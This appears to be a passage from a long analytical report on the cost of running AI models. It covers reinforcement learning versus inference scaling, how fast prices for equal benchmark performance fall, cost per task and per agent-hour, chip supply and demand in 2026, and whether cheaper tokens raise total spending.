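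More training can reduce the number of tokens a model needs. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that OpenAI's o3, trained with roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor o1, matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. That increase added little to the total cost of training because reinforcement learning was still a tiny part of it. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. From OpenAI's charts, Ord estimates that 100 times as much thinking at run time raises scores as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning.

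Using more compute per task would greatly reduce the number of copies that can run. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a new model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. The imaginary cluster would handle 4,600 conversations instead of 460,000. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people.

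Ord's evidence is strongest for the first reasoning models. The comparison of Claude models covers one pair, and the 10,000-fold figure comes from the slopes of a few charts, some without numbers on the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in reply that better methods can make reinforcement learning much more efficient, and cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which one method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but in early 2026 OpenAI's models began improving much faster at predicting text.

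According to the reply, new abilities can be expensive at first but probably don't stay so. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Distilling an expensive model's long reasoning into a cheaper model also turns a cost per use into a training cost. If the cost of a given ability falls 5 to 10 times a year, which is the reply's rough estimate, a hundredfold increase in cost is offset in two to three years.

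Customers don't always need the extra tokens either. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined 151 runs on seven benchmarks and found that reasoning gave better value on tasks with many dependent steps than on tasks that mostly require recall. A customer who always wants the best performance on hard problems would still face the cost Ord describes, because they switch to a new model before the old one becomes cheap.

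### Cost as a share of human cost

A rising cost per task doesn't by itself show that Ord is right, because newer models also take on bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost of the AI with the cost of a person doing the same work. Suppose a model costs $5 to do a job that a person would do for $50, and its successor costs $50 to do a job that a person would do for $500. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. If the successor instead costs $500 to do the larger job, its new ability comes from extra computation, and it is no longer cheaper than the person.

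To test which view is right, researchers would therefore have to give successive models the same range of tasks and record how often each succeeds at a given share of the human cost. Amodei's prediction of millions of useful copies requires newer models to succeed at longer tasks while still costing a small share of what a human would. On Ord's account, the longest tasks each new model can do should cost a growing share, approaching or exceeding the human cost. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it illustrated the argument with invented data. A reader suggested the simpler check of whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

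## Prices for equal performance: how fast the charge for a given ability falls

Customers can buy the same level of ability for much less each year, but only if they keep switching to newer models, because models already on sale rarely get cheaper. Most studies that track the cheapest way to reach a fixed test score find that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 60 a year. Across all the models on sale, the price per token at equal quality has fallen more slowly, by about 40% to 70% a year, and by one measure it did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

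### From $60 to six cents

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) gave an early estimate. It was written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and so has an interest in optimistic trends. Appenzeller tracked the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 out of 100 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only OpenAI's GPT-3 could reach that score, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, reached it for $0.06, a thousandfold fall in price, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 made possible in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

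The price of the best available model did not fall. In November 2024, OpenAI's leading model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

### A range from 9 to 900

In March 2025, Epoch AI applied the same idea to six benchmarks covering general knowledge, PhD-level science, mathematics (two tests), coding, and people's preferences between chatbots. For each benchmark, the researchers used a record-setting model's score as the threshold. They went through later models in order of release and kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before it. If this left at least four prices, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time, and its slope gives the yearly fall. The price weighted input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens.

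These are the models they kept for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the science test:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

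The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year. The fitted rate is higher because the line starts above the actual price of GPT-4 and ends below that of Phi 4. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months. Over the next seven months, the price dropped by one cent, although the cheapest model got much better.

The threshold is also low, given that guessing alone would score about 25% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its scores at around 3 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku only just qualified, so a slightly unlucky run would have excluded it from the series.

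Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. Judging by the fitted prices, the slowest falls were for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU and on the coding test, both about 9-fold, and the fastest was for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. The fastest trend is based on four models released within seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 62-fold. A 900-fold fall over a full year would have taken the price below one cent, but the cheapest model in the data cost seven cents.

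Epoch AI warned that the fastest price falls were recent and might not last. When it excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

The study left out reasoning models, whose price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer. In February 2026, Epoch AI called the study less than ideal evidence for that reason. It also said the study was probably unusually vulnerable to models trained on benchmark questions or very similar material.

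### Pricing the whole test

A more direct approach is to add up what it costs to run a model through an entire benchmark. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include reasoning models. They then fitted this equation:

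log(price of the run) = constant + *a* × logit(score) + *b* × time

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient *b* gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a customer would have little reason to choose it.

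| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

The researchers summarise this as prices falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The software result is based on only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes a rise in price.

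*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) also measures the cost of whole tasks, but finds a much faster fall. It uses WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems for which a model writes code and improves it after feedback. For every score from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points, it tracks the cost per task of the cheapest model to reach that score. This cost halves roughly every two months, which is a 64-fold fall each year. Two other reasonable ways of fitting the same data give halving times of 2.4 and 1.7 months, or 33-fold and 146-fold a year. Estimates from a second coding benchmark, Aider Polyglot, range from 1.0 to 2.4 months, though its results go back only about a year.

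The analysis also shows that the estimated rate of decline depends heavily on the date assigned to a price. GPT-4's June 2023 version cost about $0.60 per WeirdML task, and Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for $0.0014, about 430 times less. Dating the lower price to Llama 3.3's release in December 2024 gives a fall of about 57-fold a year. But the tests used summer 2025 prices, and hosts may have been charging less by then than at the model's release. If the lower price was first available in summer 2025, the fall was about 21-fold a year.

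GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about a ninth of the tokens, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. A series tracking only token prices would have shown an increase. The fivefold rate is at the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate for the general trend, which matches the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

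### Why the rates differ

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons their rate is so far below Epoch AI's median of 50. They count every token a model uses, so a model that reasons at length doesn't look cheap just because its price per token is low. Their data start in April 2024, after a period when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

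The first reason can't explain the whole gap, because the WeirdML analysis also counts every token and still finds a 64-fold fall. Epoch AI also checked this for six of its trends and found that the cost of running the benchmarks fell about as fast as the price per token. The largest difference was 200-fold a year against 400-fold. That check covered only models that don't reason at length, so token counts probably matter more for newer models.

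The second reason fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the studies choose models. Epoch AI and the WeirdML analysis start each series with the first model to reach a score, which is often expensive for its ability, and then follow only record-low prices. Gundlach and colleagues fit one trend through many models at different scores. When they grouped the models into bands by score and followed only the cheapest in each, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The choice of score threshold can therefore matter more than the choice between pricing tokens and pricing whole runs.

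Price trends based on few data points are also easy to distort. With four or five prices, one unusually low price can determine the slope, and converting a decline over a few months into a yearly rate magnifies the error.

Tuning models to benchmarks makes prices for equal performance seem to fall faster than they do. A small new model trained on questions like those in a test can match an older, larger model's score without being as useful. Epoch AI notes that models distilled from larger ones, which are often the cheapest in a series, do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere.

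### Competition, hardware and better methods

A price can also fall because the seller accepts a smaller profit. This matters for forecasts because price cuts from competition have to end once the price is close to the provider's cost, while cuts from better technology can continue.

Outsiders can't see what it costs OpenAI or Google to serve a model, but competition between hosts should push the lowest price of an open-weight model close to the cost of serving it, according to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* The researchers used this idea in *The Price of Progress* to split the fall in price into three factors:

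yearly fall in price = competition × hardware × algorithms

The researchers estimate the competition factor by dividing the fall in price for closed-weight models by the fall for open-weight models. The table instead divides their figures for all models by the open-weight figures, so that the three factors multiply to the overall fall. Dividing the open-weight fall by the improvement in hardware gives the part due to algorithms.

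| Factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here means everything that isn't hardware or competition, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The estimate of about threefold a year is similar to older estimates of how fast training became more efficient.

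The hardware factor seems slightly too high. The researchers assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI study they cite found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which lowers costs by only 23%. Using 23% would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5 or 3.6.

The competition factor is much less certain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval is 2.2 to 9.6 for open-weight models and 2.4 to 11.5 for all models, so the data are consistent with competition having had no effect. Hosts of open-weight models may also have cut their margins over the period, in which case some of the threefold gain attributed to algorithms came from competition. Some hosts also charge extra for speed. The researchers always used the cheapest host to limit this problem, but they acknowledge that doing so may not eliminate it.

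Their earlier analysis, which used prices from mid-2025, estimated with a regression that prices for open-weight models fell by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. The estimate rose to a factor of about 12 when the analysis instead followed the cheapest model in each band of scores. It also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Epoch AI's price series gives input three times the weight of output, so it would overstate the savings for customers whose models write long chains of reasoning.

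Costs can also fall without prices falling. If a developer leaves a model's price unchanged for a year while chips and software improve, its cost of serving the model falls and its profit on each token rises.

### The whole market

Developers mostly keep a model's price unchanged. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied models sold through OpenRouter, which resells access to most developers' models. They found that a closed-weight model's posted price had a 4.8% chance of changing in a given month. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from across the market. Zhu tracked each model's own price from month to month and found that prices fell by just 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

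Almost all of the savings come from new models that offer more for a similar price. To measure them, both studies use a hedonic index, a method that statisticians developed for products such as computers, whose quality changes quickly. Zhu first combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = constant + *β* × capability + effect of the month

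Here *β* measures how much price rises with capability at a given time, and the month effects track how the price of equal capability changes. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price rose by about 7% a year, while the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in total. A model one standard deviation more capable typically cost about 75% more. After adjusting for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%).

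Zhang and colleagues found that prices fell faster, by about 70% a year, using data from 2024 to October 2026. Expressed the way the earlier studies do, a 40% annual fall divides the price by 1.7 each year, and a 70% fall divides it by 3.3.

These rates are lower partly because an index covers every price on the list. Suppose ten models of equal ability cost $5 per million tokens and an eleventh is released at $0.50. A study of the cheapest model would record a 90% fall. An index that gives every model the same weight would record a 19% fall, even if most customers switched to the new model.

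The measured rate of decline therefore depends heavily on which models customers buy. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu's index fell about 7-fold a year when all models were weighted equally and about 21-fold when they were weighted by tokens sold. Both estimates have wide margins of error and cover only one marketplace and one year, but they are within the range found by studies that track the cheapest model.

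OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue there within twelve weeks of its first month on sale. Large companies that have tested their systems with one model probably switch more slowly, so they would get the savings later.

Zhu also checked for signs that some models had trained on the benchmark questions. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six showed such signs. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models but changed the distances between them. The estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 40% to 29%, with an interval that includes no fall. This problem could affect a study that relies on a single benchmark even more.

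All of these figures are list prices. Large customers negotiate discounts, and providers charge less for text a model has recently processed or for work that can wait. If such discounts have grown, the prices customers pay have fallen faster than the indices.

### Prices in 2026

The whole fall in Zhu's main index came in 2025. Much of it came in three separate months when cheap, capable models appeared: February (DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini), May (small versions of GPT-4.1) and September (small versions of GPT-5). Over the first seven months of 2026, the index rose by about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. At its 2025 pace, it would have fallen by about 40%.

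The finding depends on leaving out August 2026. Including that month would raise the yearly fall over the whole period from 40% to 52%. However, Zhu took the August prices from a different source, and only 9 of July's 295 listings carried over. Among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median change was zero, so the apparent drop probably comes from the change of source. But Zhu decided to exclude August after seeing the result, overriding a rule set in advance.

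The lowest prices in Zhu's data also fell more slowly than the earlier studies suggest. Among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year up to July 2026. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57% a year, though that figure is sensitive to errors in the capability estimates.

Nobody has established why token prices stopped falling. Demand for tokens may have grown faster than the computing capacity to produce them, which would let providers keep prices up even while their costs fell. It may also be chance, since a few cheap releases account for so much of the decline in 2025 that half a year without one could look like a change in the trend.

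The cost of completing a task may still have kept falling, because newer models can do the same work with fewer tokens. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, this estimate, by Epoch AI's Emberson and Roodman, tracks the cost of completing tasks at a fixed level of performance since 2023, across different models, reasoning settings and token limits. The decline is slightly faster than the 5 to 10 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for a shorter period.

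Zhu's figures per completed task show no clear decline, but they are a poor test of the 13-fold estimate. Zhu applied token counts from a single set of measurements in mid-2026 to every earlier month, and included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. The 13-fold rate is therefore the best recent estimate for whole tasks, although it is an average since 2023, and costs could have fallen more slowly in 2026.

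## Bills for whole tasks and total use: what the best systems cost to run

Bills for customers who always want the best model have not fallen the way prices for equal performance have. In September 2026, the top-ranked model cost 20% more per task than its predecessor, even after a price cut. Models slightly behind the leader cost a fraction as much. Where researchers have compared AI with people on the same work, AI is usually far cheaper. Total spending keeps rising because people are using much more AI, and demand appears to be growing faster than the supply of chips.

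### How a price cut can raise the bill

An AI agent does a job in many steps. The model processes the job's history again at each step, so an agent reads far more text than it writes. Providers charge much less for text that is still in the model's cache.

Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens of cached text it reads and $50 per million tokens it writes. Its successor costs $0.25 for cached text and still $50 for writing, but it works longer on the same task.

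| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens read | 2 million, for $2.00 | 4 million, for $1.00 |
| Tokens written | 100,000, for $5.00 | 150,000, for $7.50 |
| Bill for the job | $7.00 | $8.50 |

The average price per token has fallen by 39%, but the number of tokens has almost doubled, so the bill is 21% higher.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached text by 75%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026).

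A model with a higher price per token can cost about the same per task if it uses fewer tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged 2.5 times as much per token as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used only a third as many tokens as Sol on a set of coding tasks, so the bill was about the same, and that it scored two points higher. On the firm's broader Intelligence Index, Astra saved fewer tokens and cost more to run than Sol.

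### The leading models of late 2026

The Intelligence Index combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis works out what each test costs per task, counting cached text, reasoning and answers, and averages the results with the same weights it uses for the scores. These are the costs it measured in late September, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026):

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Score compared with GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
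|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | – | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 6 points lower | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 5 points lower | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | 1 point lower | $0.72 |

A customer who accepted a score one point lower paid less than a quarter as much. By mid-November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

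The highest-scoring model is still expensive to run. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, leads the index with 65 points, eight more than GPT-6.2 Sol. At its maximum setting it costs $26.54 per task, the highest of the 73 models compared in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It also takes 44 minutes per task, while the median model takes 13.

That $26.54 can't be compared with the September figures, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October. It added 70 scientific research tasks and a coding test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, and it dropped three older tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Smaller revisions also affect the results. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*) and $3.26 a few weeks later, at the same token prices. On the earlier version, it also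 scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

For someone running long jobs on Fable 5.2, the share of text read from the cache matters much more than Anthropic's 20% price cut, which lowered the list price per million tokens from $10 to $8 for reading and from $50 to $40 for writing. Over the whole index, the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about a hundred read for each one written. Writing cost about $11,000. Reading would have cost about $226,000 at full price, but only about $4,500 if every token had qualified for the 98% cache discount. The actual reading cost was somewhere in between, because the model has to process each piece of text once before it can be read from the cache.

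Customers can also pay double the token price for Fable 5.2's fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Do agents cost more per hour as their tasks get longer?

METR, an independent evaluator, rates an AI agent by its time horizon: the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon of the best agents has grown exponentially for years. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, from December 2025, asked whether the cost had grown even faster. He defined an agent's hourly cost as

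hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

If costs grow faster than the length of the tasks agents can complete, the newest agents become less competitive with people. Ord compared that outcome to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

METR had published a chart of how each agent's horizon rises with its budget. The curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, and Ord read hourly costs off them.

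| Worker | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost near the limit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | – | $120, for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, for tasks of an hour and a half |
| Human software engineer | $120 | – |

Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but he acknowledged its weaknesses. He had curves for only a few models and did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5, which account for much of the upward trend, from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive model.

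A later reply on LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, used METR's data on individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the reply took completed tasks about as long as the model's time horizon and divided the token cost by what a person would have charged. Recent leading models cost about 3% as much as the person, and this share had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

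The two methods disagree because Ord's numerator is the spending limit an agent needs to reach a given horizon. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve through successes and failures at all task lengths, so a few successes on very long tasks raise it, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for them. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. In effect, Ord's method divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. By the reply's estimate, this overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, and that much variation is enough to hide a real trend or create a false one.

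According to the reply, the horizon doubled about every three months with no limit on spending, and would still have done so if spending had been capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. If progress had come mostly from high spending, the strictest cap should have slowed it.

This is better evidence on the trend than Ord's chart, though 3% is probably too low for a typical job, because agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Counting failed attempts noticeably raised the cost of o1 and o3, since their failed attempts were also expensive. The token costs are also estimates, because METR's data don't separate input from output. But these errors would have to vary greatly between models to hide a steep rise.

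Ord's figures are still relevant to a customer who wants everything the newest model can do, but that cost may soon fall. In Epoch AI's example of a tenfold yearly fall, a $50,000 job would cost $500 two years later.

### Paying for failures

An agent working at its time horizon fails half the time, so a customer pays for two attempts, on average, per success. At 3% of the human cost per attempt, a success costs 6%, plus whatever it costs to notice the failures. Longer tasks are worse. *Agent economics*, a rough model based on other work by Ord, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which is the agent's time horizon. For a task *n* horizons long, this gives

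cost of a success ÷ human cost = *r* × 2^*n*

where *r* is the cost of one attempt as a share of the human cost. With *r* at 3%, the agent is as expensive as the person when the task is about five horizons long. Making the agent ten times cheaper extends that limit only to about 8.4 horizons. Doubling the horizon doubles the limit, so reliability matters more than price for long jobs.

The exponential growth depends on starting over after every failure. A customer who splits a long job into parts and checks each one repeats only the part that went wrong, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the job. The exponential model is most relevant to work where mistakes stay hidden until the end.

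If an attempt costs only a few percent of a person's pay, customers can also afford to spend more on each attempt. The extra spending helps much more in some fields than in others. In an early success in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored much higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles when it could use far more computation.

Physics provides one of the most favourable cost comparisons between AI and human labour. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. Eight hours of work would cost $960 at the $120 an hour in METR's data for software engineers, so the AI cost about 0.3% as much. But these were well-defined problems with a single answer, and a person still has to choose which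 calculations are worth doing and check the results.

### What organisations spend

Total spending can be high even when each task costs little, if people hand over enough tasks. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That would pay for 20 hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, and it comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reported that some researchers were already using more than $7,000 a day in September.

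Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models as gross profit, so $2,400 of its own use at list prices would cost the company around $1,200. During a chip shortage, however, OpenAI also gives up whatever customers would have paid for the same computing.

Ordinary companies spend much less per person. According to reports that Epoch AI collected in May 2026, some of Apple's software engineers have an allowance of up to $300 a day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per employee per day, most of them probably input tokens. ITPro describes token costs as a recurring problem for businesses over the past year and cites the research firm Gartner's projection that they could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028.

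Agents are a large part of the reason. O'Reilly's *This week in AI* explains that a single task can turn into dozens of model calls when an agent searches, uses tools, checks its own work and starts other agents to help. It also reports a forecast that organisations would spend about $23 billion on cloud computing for running models in 2026 and $19 billion for training them, which would make 2026 the first year that spending on running models exceeds spending on training.

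The benefits of using AI models may be growing as fast as the costs. A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* pointed to OpenAI's argument that stronger models lead to better products, more users and more revenue. Use by OpenAI's own staff is weak evidence that the benefits are keeping up, because the researchers don't pay for their tokens and the company has strategic reasons to automate its research that few other employers share.

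### Demand for tokens and the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The chips are the GB200 and GB300, NVIDIA's latest generation at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The researchers calculated how long the arithmetic and the memory reads would take, then adjusted the results to fit 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their theoretical computing speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed.

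| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million |

How much text a set of chips can produce therefore depends mostly on how much text each request contains. The same chips can produce 40 times as much in short exchanges as in long agent sessions.

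Demand is harder to measure. About 30 million people worldwide work as software engineers, and a little under half of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If that share of engineers each used as much as Meta's employees or the heaviest users at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but might fall far below it if requests were long.

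Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens these chips can supply for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has an outside estimate for all providers. If both rates continued, demand for typical coding requests would exceed supply in about five months under the high estimate of demand and about three years under the low one.

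The tenfold figure counts tokens that providers actually processed, so they must have had enough chips to process them. If use grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, providers must have made up the difference by using idle chips, serving smaller models or serving the same models more efficiently. Much of the growth may have been in tokens that are cheap to produce, such as the summaries in Google's search results. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models or request lengths account for the growth. It more recently estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which leaves a smaller gap.

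### Price rises and usage limits in 2026

Chips became more expensive to rent in early 2026, as they should if demand outgrows supply. The price of renting an H100, a chip NVIDIA launched in 2022, rose by around 30% between November 2025 and April 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Customers who couldn't get newer chips were turning to old ones. Amazon had almost sold out of access to its Trainium2 chips, and the three big makers of memory had already sold most of their supply for 2026. Under the depreciation formula that Cottier and colleagues used, a chip should lose 28% of its value each year, so a rise in rent of around 30% in five months is a sign of scarcity.

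The prices of the best models changed less regularly. The price of OpenAI's most expensive general model rose from $20 to $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, when Astra came out, then fell to $40 in November. Anthropic cut its top price from $50 to $40 the same month. OpenAI also charged half as much for its second-tier model, GPT-6 Sol, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Sol price cuts came within weeks of the Astra price rise, so customers could see a large rise or a large fall depending on which model they treated as the successor.

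Average prices seem to have fallen over the summer. ITPro cites an index of spending on tokens that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents on 5 September. Such an average can fall because providers cut prices or because customers move to cheaper models and reuse more cached text. Only price cuts make the same work cheaper for a customer who changes nothing.

Providers can also ration use without changing the price. Epoch AI noted in May that Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered them incentives to work at quieter times. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses the full allowance pays twice as much per token if the allowance is halved. Subscription prices have mostly stayed the same while companies have added more expensive plans, such as OpenAI's $200-a-month tier, so this kind of increase would not show up in list prices.

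A shortage seems to have made computing more expensive in the first half of the year without stopping price cuts on models in the second. Long contracts protect large providers from some of the increase in chip rental prices, and better software lets them serve more tokens with each chip. Competition may explain the November cuts, in which Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the prices of their best models to the same level within eight days of each other.

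### Is it the Jevons effect?

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. People often apply the same idea to AI and say that cheaper tokens will increase total spending on them. Whether that happens depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand, *ε*:

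use ∝ price^(−*ε*), so spending = price × use ∝ price^(1−*ε*)

Cheaper AI increases total spending only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than one. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, use rises to 2.8 times its earlier level and spending rises by 41%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same price cut raises use by 41% and spending falls by 29%.

The growth in token use doesn't by itself establish a Jevons effect, because use would have grown even at constant prices. Models improved, companies built them into more products and more people learned to use them. The number of tokens processed grew about tenfold a year, while in the market-wide indices the price per token at equal quality fell by 40% to 70% a year. If the fall in price had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be between 1.9 and 4.5, which would support the Jevons effect. If it had caused only a doubling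 of use and other changes the remaining fivefold growth, the elasticity would be between 0.6 and 1.4, and cheaper tokens might have reduced spending.

Events in 2026 suggest that these other changes matter a great deal. Zhu's index shows no fall in the quality-adjusted price of tokens in the first seven months of the year, yet Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Some of that growth could be a delayed response to the price falls of 2025, since companies take time to redesign their work around a new tool. The cost of completing a task may also have kept falling even though token prices didn't. But only a very long delay or a very large fall in the cost per task could account for most of the growth.

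OpenAI's researchers sharply increased their use of coding agents in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when they got access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, they began using far more AI when they got a better model, which OpenAI soon sold at 2.5 times the price of the previous one. The company also reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Doubling the success rate is a reason to give agents more work even if their tokens cost the same.

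The Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency increases total use, probably operates in some cases. Epoch AI notes that greater efficiency makes new uses worth paying for, and few people would let an agent reread its history a hundred times at the full input price. Efficiency can also reduce demand for large models, because customers move work to small ones that have become good enough, so total spending could rise or fall.

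A better test would follow the same customers after a price cut on a model that otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic and OpenAI cut the prices of their top models by 20% in November, but both companies replaced the models on the day they cut the prices. Spending on these models will rise if customers buy more than 25% more tokens, though sales figures alone won't show whether customers were responding to the lower price or the better model.

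## Who can afford frontier AI: evidence from developers, budgets and the lag of cheaper models

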